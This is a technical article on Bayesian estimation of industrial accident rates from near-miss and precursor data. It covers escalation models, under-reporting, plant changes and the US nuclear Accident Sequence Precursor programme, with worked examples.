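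An old site with a true rate of 0.50 events a year would typically have five events in ten years. Suppose the analyst used an industry-wide distribution of Gamma(2, 20), which gives rates of 0.50 or more a probability of only about one in 2,000. The site's estimated rate would be (2 + 5)/(20 + 10), or 0.23 a year, less than half the true rate. If the analyst knew that old sites had higher rates and gave them their own distribution, such as Gamma(10, 20), the same record would give 15/30, or 0.50. With more data, the analyst could instead let the mean rate vary with age. The sites would then need to be exchangeable only after allowing for age.

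El-Gheriani criticises earlier blowout studies on these grounds. Their precursors came from different regions, well types and stages of work, and their Gulf of Mexico counts included blowouts caused by ship collisions and storms. A rig's record of controlling kicks is poor evidence about its chance of being hit by a ship. But El-Gheriani's own proposal is open to the same objection, since it would combine data from different regions and operating conditions, and even from chemical plants, nuclear plants and mines. A hierarchical model allows for differences between such sources, but it can't correct for an analyst ignoring known causes of those differences.

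Narrower data make the assumption easier to defend. Holand's *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP Systems and Well Kicks* covers kicks and blowout-preventer failures in 259 wells begun in the Gulf of Mexico between 2007 and 2009, all in water more than 2,000 feet deep. It includes only the periods when the preventer was on the wellhead. It counts sidetracks, which are new holes branching off an existing well, as separate wells, so several of the 259 may share a rig, a crew and a preventer. An analyst who treated them as independent sites would overstate the strength of the evidence.

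Records from different years may not be exchangeable either. Halim found that failures due to design flaws and inadequate job safety analysis became less frequent offshore, while most other contributors got worse. Old records of the contributors that got worse would make a site look safer than it now is.

### Checking the method against later failures

Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tested such methods on American nuclear plants' records of failures during operation in five kinds of component, including pumps, compressors and chillers. They estimated each plant's failure rates in nine ways, using only the failures from 1998 to 2000, then compared the estimates with the plant's actual rates from 2001 to 2015.

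Three methods had the smallest average errors, sometimes about half those of the plants' own raw rates. One was an empirical Bayes method that doesn't assume a particular shape for the common distribution. Another was the James–Stein estimator, a standard formula that moves every estimate towards the average. The third, to the researchers' surprise, was a single rate for the whole industry, although a statistical test had clearly rejected the idea that the plants were identical. Three years of data on a part that seldom fails contain so little information about one plant that chance variation in the raw rates caused more error than ignoring the real differences between plants.

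The other empirical Bayes methods, including those that fit a gamma distribution, ranked in a middle group with the raw rates. The test therefore supported the general idea of using other plants' data more than it supported the usual version of the model. The two methods that updated a supposedly uninformative prior with only the plant's own data did worst.

Even the best empirical Bayes method was less accurate than the plant's own raw rate for 33 of the 99 plants with pump data, and in 75 of 218 cases across all five components. Gribok and colleagues point out that analysts can't know beforehand which plants these will be, and that the errors can be especially large for a plant with unusually frequent failures. The method moves such a plant's estimate down towards the average, so if its equipment really is that bad, the analyst will underestimate the risk at one of the industry's most dangerous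 sites.

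## Does a near-miss mean that an accident is more likely or less likely?

A gas leak that disperses without catching fire shows that the plant leaks, but also that the plant came through a leak unharmed. An analyst could therefore read this near-miss as a warning or as proof that the protection works. The gamma and beta updates described earlier are enough to work out which reading is right in a given case.

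### Splitting the accident rate

The accident rate is the precursor rate, λ, multiplied by the escalation probability, q, the probability that a precursor becomes a major accident. Chow, Oliver and Vignaux (1990), in *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk*, used such a split to forecast reactor core melts. They treated severe accidents as minor incidents that had grown worse, and took their priors from engineers' judgement. *Forecasting severe nuclear accidents*, a University of California report on this kind of model, says the model's forecasts are more accurate than those based on severe accidents alone because they are less uncertain. Lower uncertainty makes the forecasts more precise, but they are more accurate only if severe accidents really do grow out of minor ones.

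Suppose the prior for λ is Gamma(a, b) and the prior for q is an independent Beta(α, β). In T years the plant has n precursors, all of them near-misses. The likelihood is proportional to

λ^n × e^(−λT) × (1 − q)^n

No factor contains both unknowns, so the analyst can update them separately. The posterior for λ is Gamma(a + n, b + T), and the posterior for q is Beta(α, β + n). The two remain independent, so the mean of their product is the product of their means:

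mean accident rate = (a + n)/(b + T) × α/(α + β + n)

The number of near-misses, n, appears in the top of one fraction and the bottom of the other. One more near-miss multiplies the estimate by

(a + n + 1)/(a + n) × (α + β + n)/(α + β + n + 1)

This is greater than one if α + β > a and less than one if α + β < a. Here α + β is the weight of the prior on escalation and a is the weight of the prior on the rate of precursors, both counted in precursors. A near-miss therefore makes an accident look more likely to someone who knows a lot about how precursors escalate and little about how often they happen. The lengths of time, b and T, don't affect the direction of the change.

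The ratio (α + β)/a also limits how much near-misses can change the estimate. With no near-misses, the estimate is aα/((α + β)(b + T)). As n grows, it approaches α/(b + T), which is (α + β)/a times as large.

### A new plant and a new relief system

Suppose the owner of a new plant that handles flammable gas expects a serious leak about once in ten years. This is little more than a guess, so the prior for the yearly leak rate is Gamma(1, 10). Industry records are much better on what happens after a leak, and imply that about one leak in 100 becomes a major accident, so the prior for that probability is Beta(1, 99).

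An older plant has the opposite problem. It has had 20 pressure surges in the past 20 years, so the prior for their rate is Gamma(20, 20). But the plant has just installed a newly designed relief system, and its engineers can only guess that one surge in ten would get past it. They give that guess as much weight as five observed surges, which makes the prior Beta(0.5, 4.5).

The table shows both plants after five years without an accident.

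| Near-misses in 5 years | Gas leaks: rate × escalation | Accidents per year | Pressure surges: rate × escalation | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 × 1.00% | 0.00067 | 0.80 × 10.0% | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.133 × 0.99% | 0.0013 | 0.84 × 8.3% | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.40 × 0.95% | 0.0038 | 1.00 × 5.0% | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.73 × 0.91% | 0.0067 | 1.20 × 3.3% | 0.040 |

Five harmless leaks make the estimated accident rate almost six times as high as it would be with none. Five harmless surges reduce it by more than a third. Enough leaks could raise the estimate a hundredfold, but surges could not cut it to less than a quarter.

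When the gas starts to leak, the owner's estimate doubles from 0.00067 to 0.00133 a year, because the plant leaks more than it seemed to. When the gas disperses, the estimate falls by only 1 percent, because the owner already expected 99 leaks in 100 to end that way. At the older plant, the start of a surge raises the estimate only from 0.080 to 0.084, and the relief system's success then lowers it to 0.070. If the system had failed, the estimate would have risen to 0.21. Surviving a precursor always leaves the estimate lower than an accident would have, but it may leave the estimate higher or lower than a quiet year would have.

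If α + β equals a, the number of near-misses doesn't affect the estimated accident rate. This happens when both priors come from the same record. Suppose an industry has logged 100 leaks in 50 years, one of which became a major accident. The priors are Gamma(100, 50) and Beta(1, 99). After five more years without an accident, the estimate is one accident divided by 55 years, or 1/55 a year, whether there were no leaks in those five years or 40.

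So near-misses improve on a plain count of accidents only if the analyst has other evidence about the precursor rate or about escalation. In a process plant, that evidence is usually about escalation, because tests of the barriers and records from similar equipment add to α + β but not to a. An analyst who has counted a precursor also normally knows how it ended, so α + β will seldom be smaller than a unless someone has changed the barriers, as at the older plant.

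### Grilo's argument about survived years

In *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo (2024) argues that the evidence suggests that the more high-risk years the world survives, the less likely the next one is to end in catastrophe. Some people seem to have the opposite intuition about such near-misses.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a high-risk year is either 50 percent or 5 percent. The probability of getting through 20 such years without a catastrophe is about one in a million if the annual chance is 50 percent, and about 36 percent if it is 5 percent. Twenty years without a catastrophe are therefore about 375,000 times as probable under the lower figure. Grilo adds that a long run of near-misses without a catastrophe should make people doubt that those events came close to catastrophe.

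This argument is about q, and it is consistent with the formula, since α/(α + β + n) falls with every near-miss. It doesn't show whether the total probability of a catastrophe rises or falls, because a run of high-risk years also suggests that such years are common. Grilo acknowledges this and concludes that the total probability tends to rise.

That conclusion depends on the prior. Grilo uses a general form of the rule of succession, which for a prior probability of one half amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After N high-risk years out of T, with no catastrophe, the probability of one next year is

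(1 + N)/(2 + T) × 1/(2 + N)

In the terms used above, a is 1 and α + β is 2, so each near-miss must raise the total. Other starting probabilities change the 2s, but a stays at 1 and α + β stays above 1. An analyst who was more certain how often high-risk years occur could reach the opposite conclusion from the same record. Both rows of the next table start with a one-half chance that a year is high-risk and a one-half chance that a high-risk year is catastrophic. They differ only in the weight of the prior on high-risk years.

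| Prior for high-risk years | None in 20 years | 10 in 20 years | 20 in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 years (Grilo) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 5 in 10 years | 8.3% | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Even with Grilo's prior, near-misses can at most double the total. The post gives the general limit as one divided by the prior probability of a high-risk year. The divisor should be the prior probability that a high-risk year is catastrophic, but the limit is the same when both probabilities are one half. The copy of *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* on a mirror of the forum has no comments, so nobody there seems to have challenged the choice of prior.

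A beta prior also lets q fall towards zero as survived events accumulate, which may be too optimistic when analysts start out knowing little about q. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) addresses this problem for robots that enter unsafe states and recover. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst states only a limited belief, such as 90 percent confidence that an unsafe state leads to catastrophe less than once in 1,000 times. Among the priors that fit this belief, the method picks the one that gives the highest posterior estimate, and this prior puts all its weight on two values.

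This example puts 90 percent of the prior weight on a q of one in 1,000 and the other 10 percent on whichever higher value raises the estimate most. Before any data, that higher value is a q of 1, or certain catastrophe, so the estimate of q is 10.1 percent. Ten survivals reduce the estimate to 0.47 percent and 100 reduce it to 0.14 percent, but no number of survivals can bring it below 0.1 percent.

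This floor can reverse the direction of the update. If the older plant's engineers used the conservative estimate for their relief system, the accident rate after five years would be 0.081 a year with no near-misses and 0.0057 with ten. With 100 near-misses it would rise again to 0.0067, because q would have almost stopped falling while the estimated rate of surges kept rising.

### Which barrier stopped it

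A single probability of escalation doesn't account for how far each event got. The table uses the same priors as before and the same hypothetical reactor, with an operator, a feed cut and a shutdown system. It shows how one high-temperature event changes the chance that the next such event becomes a runaway.

| What stopped the event | Operator fails | Feed cut fails | Shutdown fails | Runaway per event |
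|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any event | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Operator | 9.1% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Feed cut | 18.2% | 4.8% | 1% | 1 in 11,600 |
| Shutdown system | 18.2% | 9.5% | 0.99% | 1 in 5,800 |

An event that reaches the shutdown system more than triples the estimated probability of escalation, because two barriers failed and only one worked. If the barriers share weaknesses, the two failures should also reduce confidence in the shutdown system, and the increase would be larger. All three events ended without harm, so an analyst who recorded only that outcome would lower the estimate each time.

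When the operator stops the event, the operator's estimated probability of failure falls by 9 percent, because the prior on the operator has a weight of ten demands. The event also adds to the count of upsets, but if the analyst's prior for their rate is equivalent to 60 upsets, one more raises the estimated rate by less than 2 percent. The overall accident estimate therefore falls, in line with the sign condition.

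When luck rather than a barrier prevents an accident, the near-miss is almost entirely evidence that an accident is more likely, because we learn that the plant's pipes break but nothing about its protection. If people stood near Millstone's steam pipe for 30 percent of the day, the probability that someone would be there when it broke was about 30 percent. That figure doesn't change because the workers happened to be at lunch. In the formula, this is like having a very large α + β.

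The American nuclear regulator grades each precursor by its conditional core damage probability, the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. Sattison lists 63 precursors for 1985, with grades from below one in a billion to above one in 100. Only one was in the top band, between one in 100 and one in ten. If each event lay in the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, that one would account for more than 80 percent of the sum of the year's grades. The count of 63 is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the year was. From 1987, the main body of the precursor programme's reports included only events graded above one in a million.

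*The fair reward problem* (2019), which discusses how to reward people when luck affects their results, favours this kind of grading because an absence of accidents is a noisy measure of performance. But the grades come from a model that could be wrong about the remaining barriers. Grilo's point about nearness suggests a way to check them. If a regulator rated 40 events at 10 percent each and none became an accident, the ratings would probably be too high, because correct ratings would give only a 1.5 percent chance of no accidents. The grades for 1985 can't be checked this way. They add up to only about 0.04 expected accidents, so a year without core damage was likely whether or not they were right.

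To use near-misses like this, a plant has to record what stopped each one. *Close calls in cyberspace* similarly proposes sorting cyberattack near-misses by whether a person or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive.

### Near-misses that make people feel safe

People often take comfort from near-misses that should worry them. In the first study of Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a narrow escape as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

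In further experiments, people who knew of a near-miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. Bayesian learning, which led the older plant's engineers to revise the escalation probability downwards, doesn't seem to explain the difference. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation, but found that people who knew of a near-miss felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

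It would have been a poor justification anyway, because Dillon and Tinsley define a near-miss as an event in which chance helped prevent the failure. Someone who escapes by luck, like the workers at lunch, has little reason to have more confidence in the protection.

People's response to a near-miss also depends on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near-misses and suggests that they change people's sense of danger without changing how likely people think the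 event is. If a chance arrangement of trees saves a house from a mudslide, the near-miss could be either kind, depending on how the owner describes it.

The effect doesn't always appear. Dillon also describes research by Dow and Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, but this false alarm had only a minor influence on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

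Experience in a hazardous job doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reports a study in which 142 pilots read fictional accounts of flights into doubtful weather. The pilots in the accounts had no instrument rating, the qualification for flying without a clear view outside. The participants treated the close calls much like the flights that ended safely.

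The space shuttle is the best-known real case. O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, had partly failed on several flights before an O-ring failure destroyed Challenger in 1986. Debris had struck the shuttle on many missions before a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia. According to *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Columbia investigation board found that NASA had grown complacent about such strikes, although its managers had recognised them as a potentially serious problem.

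Harmless strikes justified only a little reassurance. Suppose debris had hit the shuttle on 100 flights without serious damage. An engineer who began with a uniform prior for q would still estimate a 1/102 chance of losing the shuttle with each further strike. This estimate assumes that all strikes are alike, but a larger piece of foam could do far more damage than any before it.

Airlines study near-misses more closely than most industries, but they still miss some warnings. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether American carriers learned from near-misses between 1990 and 2007. According to Newswise's summary, airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, but learned from near-misses only when the signs of risk were obvious. They responded to fires and ice on the wings, which had caused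 accidents before, but paid less attention to events such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

This is sensible up to a point, because past accidents show that fires and ice can escalate. But an event that has happened only a few times may still have a high probability of escalating, even if it has never caused an accident. At the older plant, after ten harmless surges, the estimated chance that the next would become an accident was still one in 30.

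## How do missing records and changes to the plant distort the estimate?

Plant staff leave relevant events out of the records, equipment wears or gets replaced, and some accidents follow paths that nobody put in the tree. Most of the calculations so far have assumed complete records and a plant that doesn't change while those records build up.

### Events that nobody reports

Let ρ be the share of events that staff record. If events occur at a rate of λ per year, the number recorded in T years follows a Poisson distribution with mean ρλT. We can't estimate ρ and λ separately from this count alone, because its distribution depends only on their product. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that a count is always consistent with complete reporting.

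Suppose a plant has 20 small leaks a year and staff report 30 percent of them, so the log lists six. One leak in 1,000 becomes a major accident. If the rest of the industry also reports 30 percent of its leaks but records every major accident, its records will contain about one accident for every 300 leaks. Multiplying six by 1/300 gives the correct rate of 0.02 accidents a year, because the estimated leak rate is too low and the estimated escalation probability is too high by the same factor.

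Managers then encourage reporting, and the recorded share of leaks doubles to 60 percent. The plant still has 20 leaks a year, but it now records 12 of them. The table uses the records from the five earlier years as the prior, Gamma(30, 5).

| Time | Estimated leaks per year | Estimated accidents per year | True accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30/5 = 6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
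| One year after | (30 + 12)/(5 + 1) = 7 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Five years after | (30 + 60)/(5 + 5) = 9 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

A manager judged on the estimated accident rate would have a reason to discourage reporting.

More years of data won't correct the error. A count of 12 recorded leaks a year is equally likely whether 20 leaks occur and 60 percent are reported or 40 occur and 30 percent are reported. An analyst who starts 80 percent sure that reporting has improved to 60 percent will still be 80 percent sure after a decade of such counts. The estimate will stay near 24 leaks a year (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40) until there is separate evidence about the reported fraction, ρ.

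### How much goes unreported

Even a plant with a good reporting culture can fail to record most events of some kinds. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse describe a study in which 21 operators at a Dutch chemical plant kept confidential diaries for 15 working days. The operators noted 33 errors that they had made and recovered from, and said they would have reported only three. The plant's near-miss system guaranteed that reporters would not be punished, and it received about two reports a day. If the other shifts were similar, the plant had six or seven of these recoveries a day, more than three times the number of reports of all kinds.

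The operators thought these errors could have been as serious as the events the plant normally recorded. None of them said they had kept quiet out of fear or shame, although some managers had expected this. They typically said that the event offered no lessons or had left no consequences. Companies may also fail to report events to the authorities. Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, examined one such failure at a high-hazard French chemical plant, focusing on the managers' motivations.

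Serious events are more likely to reach a database than minor ones. *Evaluating differences between maritime accident databases* (Dugan and Utne, 2023) compares a widely used commercial database with US Coast Guard records of 6,620 ship casualties from 2014 to 2021. The commercial database contained 36 percent of the serious casualties but only 3 percent of the others. Serious casualties therefore made up 44 percent of the cases found in both sources, compared with 6 percent of the Coast Guard records. An analyst who estimated the escalation probability from the shared cases and the precursor rate from a complete log would overestimate the rate of serious accidents about sevenfold.

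Reporting can also change suddenly. In *Investigation and analysis of ship to platform collision incidents*, Loughney, Wang and colleagues found that recorded collisions between ships and British offshore platforms rose from eight in 1988 to 21 in 1989. If the recorded rate had stayed the same, the chance of a jump that large would have been only about 1 percent. A fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in July 1988, and new rules in 1989 let offshore workers elect safety representatives. Loughney and colleagues think both probably increased reporting, but they have no count of unreported collisions to confirm this.

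### Estimating the missing share

Automatic alarm logs do not depend on someone deciding to report an event. But moving an alarm limit changes the alarm count even if the process behaves as before.

For events that no sensor detects, an audit can measure ρ. Suppose auditors search two years of maintenance orders and find 40 leaks, 12 of which are in the near-miss log. With a uniform prior, the posterior for ρ is Beta(13, 29), with a mean of 31 percent and a 90 percent interval of about 20 to 43 percent. Six recorded leaks a year would then correspond to 14 to 30 actual leaks. The audit would still miss any leak that never led to a maintenance order.

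Statisticians use the same kind of evidence in fuller models. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) describes combining doubtful counts with counts known to be complete. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) instead uses an informative prior on the overall reporting rate. It also models late reports, which otherwise make the most recent months look safer than they were.

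Comparing two incomplete lists can also show how many events are missing from both. Suppose one list has 60 events, another has 50, and 30 appear on both. The first list includes 30 of the second's 50, or 60 percent. If it also includes 60 percent of all events, there were 100. This is the capture–recapture method, which biologists use to count animals. Hassel, Asbjornslett and Hole applied several versions of it to ship accidents in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*.

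The simple version assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 20 serious events, which each list includes 90 percent of the time, and 80 minor ones, which each includes 20 percent of the time. Each list will have about 34 events, with about 19 in common, and the method will give an estimate of only 60 events in total. Applying it separately to serious and minor events gives the correct total of 100.

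### Successes that nobody writes down

A failed valve usually leads to a repair order, but nobody may write anything down when the valve works. If a barrier fails with probability p and staff log every failure but only a share s of the successes, the failure rate in the log will be

p/(p + s(1 − p))

The table shows the result for a barrier that really fails once in 100 demands, and for two such barriers that fail independently.

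| Successes logged | Apparent failure probability | Apparent probability that both fail | Overestimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.01% | none |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.04% | 4 times |
| 10% | 9.2% | 0.84% | 84 times |
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 2,500 times |

A correct prior only delays the error from unrecorded successes, because the incomplete data increasingly outweigh it as the log grows. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 99) and the barrier fails three times in 300 demands. With the full record, the estimate stays at 1 percent. If the log has the three failures but only 30 successes, the estimate is 4/133, or 3.0 percent. A log ten times as long, with the same share of successes missing, would raise it to 7.2 percent. The solvent-tank calculation had the same fault because it left out the batches that didn't overflow.

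The missing number is often in another plant record, such as the alarm log. If staff write down only failed tests, the analyst can estimate how many tests they ran from the maintenance schedule, provided they kept to it. The analyst then has to consider whether a planned test is as demanding as a real emergency.

If the number of demands remains uncertain, the analyst can give it a prior too. Roy and colleagues list work by Martz and Picard (1995) and Martz and Hamada (2003) on the related problem of estimating event rates when counts and operating time are uncertain. Suppose a valve has failed three times in either 100 or 500 demands, which the analyst considers equally likely. With the same Beta(1, 99) prior on the failure probability, the estimate would be 2.0 percent for 100 demands and 0.67 percent for 500. Three failures are somewhat more probable in 500 demands, so that case gets 60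 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.2 percent.

### Old data from a changed plant

Even complete records can mislead if the plant has changed. Suppose a plant has ten upsets a year for ten years, and then ageing equipment doubles the rate. Three years later, averaging over all 13 years gives 160/13, or 12.3 upsets a year, when the true rate is 20.

One remedy is to discount old data, as the network software described earlier can do. Each year the analyst multiplies the accumulated count and exposure by a factor below one, then adds the new year's figures. The table compares three factors.

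| Yearly factor | Estimate three years after the rate doubles to 20 | Typical random error after ten steady years at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 12.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 18.8 | 1.8 |

Discounting should make the analyst less certain, but when events are rare it can make the plant look safer instead. Suppose the prior for serious leaks is Gamma(1, 10), and ten years pass without one. The ordinary estimate is 1/20, or 0.05 a year. If the analyst discounts both the prior and the data by a factor of 0.8 a year, the estimate falls to 0.019, because the prior's one imaginary leak loses weight each year while new leak-free years are added. If the analyst discounts only the data and keeps the prior at full weight, the estimate is 0.069.

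A repair with a known date calls for a sharper discount of the records from before it. If the plant replaces an inlet valve that has failed six times in 200 demands, the old record is weak evidence about the new valve. If the new valve is the same model in the same service, the analyst might give the old record a tenth of its weight, counting it as 0.6 failures in 20 demands. Fewer failures after a repair don't prove that the repair worked, because people tend to make repairs after a run of failures, and part of that run may have been chance.

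When the date of a change is unknown, the analyst can estimate it along with the rates by using a change-point model. The analyst calculates how probable the data are for each possible date, with separate rates before and after, and compares these probabilities with the one from a model with no change. Suppose a plant has 2, 1, 2, 6, 5 and 7 upsets in six successive years. The analyst starts with a 50 percent chance of no change, divides the other 50 percent equally among the five gaps between years, and gives each rate a Gamma(1, 0.25) prior.

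The data raise the probability of a change to 82 percent, with 53 percent for a change between the third and fourth years. Averaging over all the possibilities gives a current rate of 5.3 upsets a year, compared with 3.8 if the rate is assumed constant. The model doesn't show whether the plant or the reporting changed. Similarly, it would detect the jump in British ship collisions but not the cause.

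### Halim's study of offshore fires

The power-law process suits gradual change better. Its failure rate at operating time t is

w(t) = (β/α) × (t/α)^(β − 1)

α sets the time scale, and β sets the trend. The rate is constant if β is 1, falls if β is lower and rises if β is higher. At β = 1.5, doubling the operating time raises the rate by 41 percent. The model assumes that a repair gets the system working again but leaves it as likely to fail as it was just before.

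Halim (2019), in *Cumulative Risk Assessment to Analyze Increased Risk Due to Impaired Barriers*, applied this model to 137 fires on American offshore platforms between 2004 and 2016. Halim's team read the regulator's report on each fire and noted contributing factors such as poor maintenance and departures from procedure. Because the number of platforms changed over the period, Halim measured time in combined years of operation across all platforms, about 2,780 per calendar year.

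Design flaws and inadequate job safety analysis seemed to become less frequent, and the other nine factors more frequent. These trends are uncertain. Halim counts departures from procedure among the worsening factors, but their β has a mean of 1.011 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so their rate was about as likely to be falling as rising. Recalculating β for design flaws from Halim's list of failure times gives about 0.91, which leaves roughly a 30 percent chance that design flaws were becoming more frequent.

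Changes in the records could also produce a trend. The regulator listed 1,547 investigations of the kind that get a shorter report, but Halim could download only 859 of those reports. If the share the regulator published varied from year to year, that would also affect β. Halim also counted operating age from 2004 for every platform already in service, so old and nearly new platforms were given the same starting age.

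The fire reports don't record departures from procedure that did no harm, so Halim assumed 600 near-misses for every fire, a ratio from an older study of 1.75 million incident reports in 21 industries. Dividing every time between fires by 600 does not change β and adds no evidence about near-misses. Halim then updated the model with three invented near-misses over 520 days at one facility, which cut the expected wait for the next near-miss from 704 days to 239. Real near-miss records from a platform could replace both the ratio and the invented events.

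### Accident paths missing from the tree

Better data on the listed barriers can't raise the probability of an accident path that the tree leaves out. The analyst can at least include a branch for events that fit no listed path. Suppose the plant with the overfilled vessel has logged 200 upsets in 20 years, and four of them fit no listed path. If the prior for the share of such upsets is Beta(1, 99), the estimated share is now 5/300, or about 1.7 percent.

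All four unexplained upsets ended harmlessly, but the plant's staff know little about how such events escalate. With a Beta(1, 9) prior and these four outcomes, the chance that the next one becomes an accident is 1/14. The unexplained branch then contributes about one accident per 840 upsets, while the tree's overflow path contributes one per 100,000. Even if only one unexplained upset in 1,000 became an accident, this branch would contribute more than the overflow path. Investigating the four upsets would therefore be more useful than refining the valves' failure probabilities.

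Events on a listed path can also be a warning if they happen much more often than the tree predicts. The tree predicts 0.2 cases in 20 years of the drain valve failing after the inlet valve has closed. If the tree were right, the probability of three such cases would be about one in 900. If three did occur, the team should look for a missing cause, such as debris in the drain line, before raising the valve's failure probability.

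Villa and colleagues describe a procedure called DyPASI for finding missing scenarios. Analysts first draw an ordinary bow-tie, then search accident databases and other sources for hazards they may have overlooked. They decide which early warnings are significant enough to pursue, work out a chain of causes and consequences for each, and add these chains to the bow-tie with suitable barriers. Villa and colleagues consider DyPASI proven. Researchers have applied it to the disasters at the Buncefield oil depot in England and in Toulouse, but they already knew what had happened, which made the relevant warnings easier to recognise. Analysts have also used it for a carbon capture plant, where they had no known disaster to guide them.

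Halim's team revised its own list of causes in a similar way. When a report mentioned a factor that wasn't on the list, the team noted it under "Others" and added it to the list if it kept recurring. The team ended up with 26 factors in addition to the regulator's nine.

After adding a branch, analysts should search the plant's old logs for events that belong there. Otherwise, the new path will seem to have begun only when someone noticed it. If they use the event that prompted the revision both to choose the new branch's prior and to update it, they count that event twice.

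## How have updated estimates compared with what happened?

Few studies have checked updated probabilities against later accidents. The longest record comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which has graded reactor events dating back to 1969. Chemical engineers have also tried their methods on a refinery that exploded and on a gas-processing plant.

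### How the nuclear programme grades an event

American reactor owners must by law report any failure or degradation of a safety function. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute, because inspectors work permanently at every plant and would readily notice an omission. For the programme's first report, published in 1982, analysts read the abstracts of about 19,400 owners' reports from 1969 to 1979. They selected 529 events in which a safety system failed when needed, two or more things failed together, or a plant lost all its outside power, along with a few other kinds of event. A closer review cut these to 169 precursors.

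The analysts then estimated each precursor's conditional core damage probability, the grade described earlier. They placed the event on an event tree and multiplied the probabilities along the branches that led to core damage. As *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains, a failure that happened gets the probability that nobody could have fixed it in time, and any further failure needed for the accident gets its ordinary probability.

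Suppose a reactor loses its main supply of cooling water and the backup pumps don't start. The first report assumed a 90 percent chance of repair if operators could easily fix a fault from the control room, and 50 percent if someone had to go to the equipment. If the last remaining way to cool the reactor fails one time in 50, the grade is 0.1 × 0.02, or one in 500, for the easy repair and 0.5 × 0.02, or one in 100, for the harder one.

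Some precursors involve no upset, such as a backup generator that is found to have been broken for a month. For these, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If outside power fails once in 20 years on average, the chance of losing it in a given month is about one in 240. If core damage would then follow one time in 100, the grade is about one in 24,000.

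The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets three probability thresholds: one in a million for a precursor, one in 10,000 for an important precursor and one in 1,000 for a significant precursor. For upsets, the lowest threshold is higher at plants where a lasting loss of feedwater or of the condenser would itself score above one in a million, which keeps routine reactor shutdowns from counting as precursors.

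### The first estimate and the objections to it

The 1982 report also added up the grades to estimate how often reactors suffer severe core damage. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), and Sattison quotes 2.3. American reactors had run for 432 reactor-years in the period, so a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 implies about one accident, and there had been one, at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

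The figure caused an argument, partly because the report compared it with much lower estimates from reactor risk models. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) detailed the industry's objections in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497 "Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents"*. They worked for Science Applications, which had done much of the original study, so the review wasn't as independent as its title suggests.

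The most thorough critic was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. It argued that the analysts had counted partial failures as complete ones, which made safety systems look unreliable. The report estimated that backup feedwater pumps failed about once in 900 demands, while the institute's figure was once in 4,650. The programme's next report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), records that industry reviewers also complained that standard event trees ignored features of particular plants. Other reviewers pointed out that the estimates had no measure of uncertainty.

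The two sides' estimates for a single event could differ greatly. The report gave the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama a 39 percent chance of leading to core damage, while the institute gave it less than 0.4 percent. Their event trees were similar, but the report treated the loss of high-pressure cooling water as certain, and the institute put its probability at 5 percent.

Basin and colleagues list both sets of grades for the 52 most serious events. Without Three Mile Island, the report's grades add up to about 0.94 accidents and the institute's to about 0.03. The totals differ by a factor of 30, even though the events and the documents describing them were the same.

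### Counting the same accident twice

The institute also objected to adding a real accident to the probabilities of accidents that didn't happen. It had a point. Suppose 100 precursors each have a 1 percent chance of becoming an accident. Adding the grades gives one expected accident, which is correct. Now suppose the analyst raises a precursor's grade to 1 if it does become an accident. Each precursor then contributes 1 with probability q and q otherwise, which averages

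q × 1 + (1 − q) × q = 2q − q²

For small q this is almost 2q, so the rule roughly doubles the estimate.

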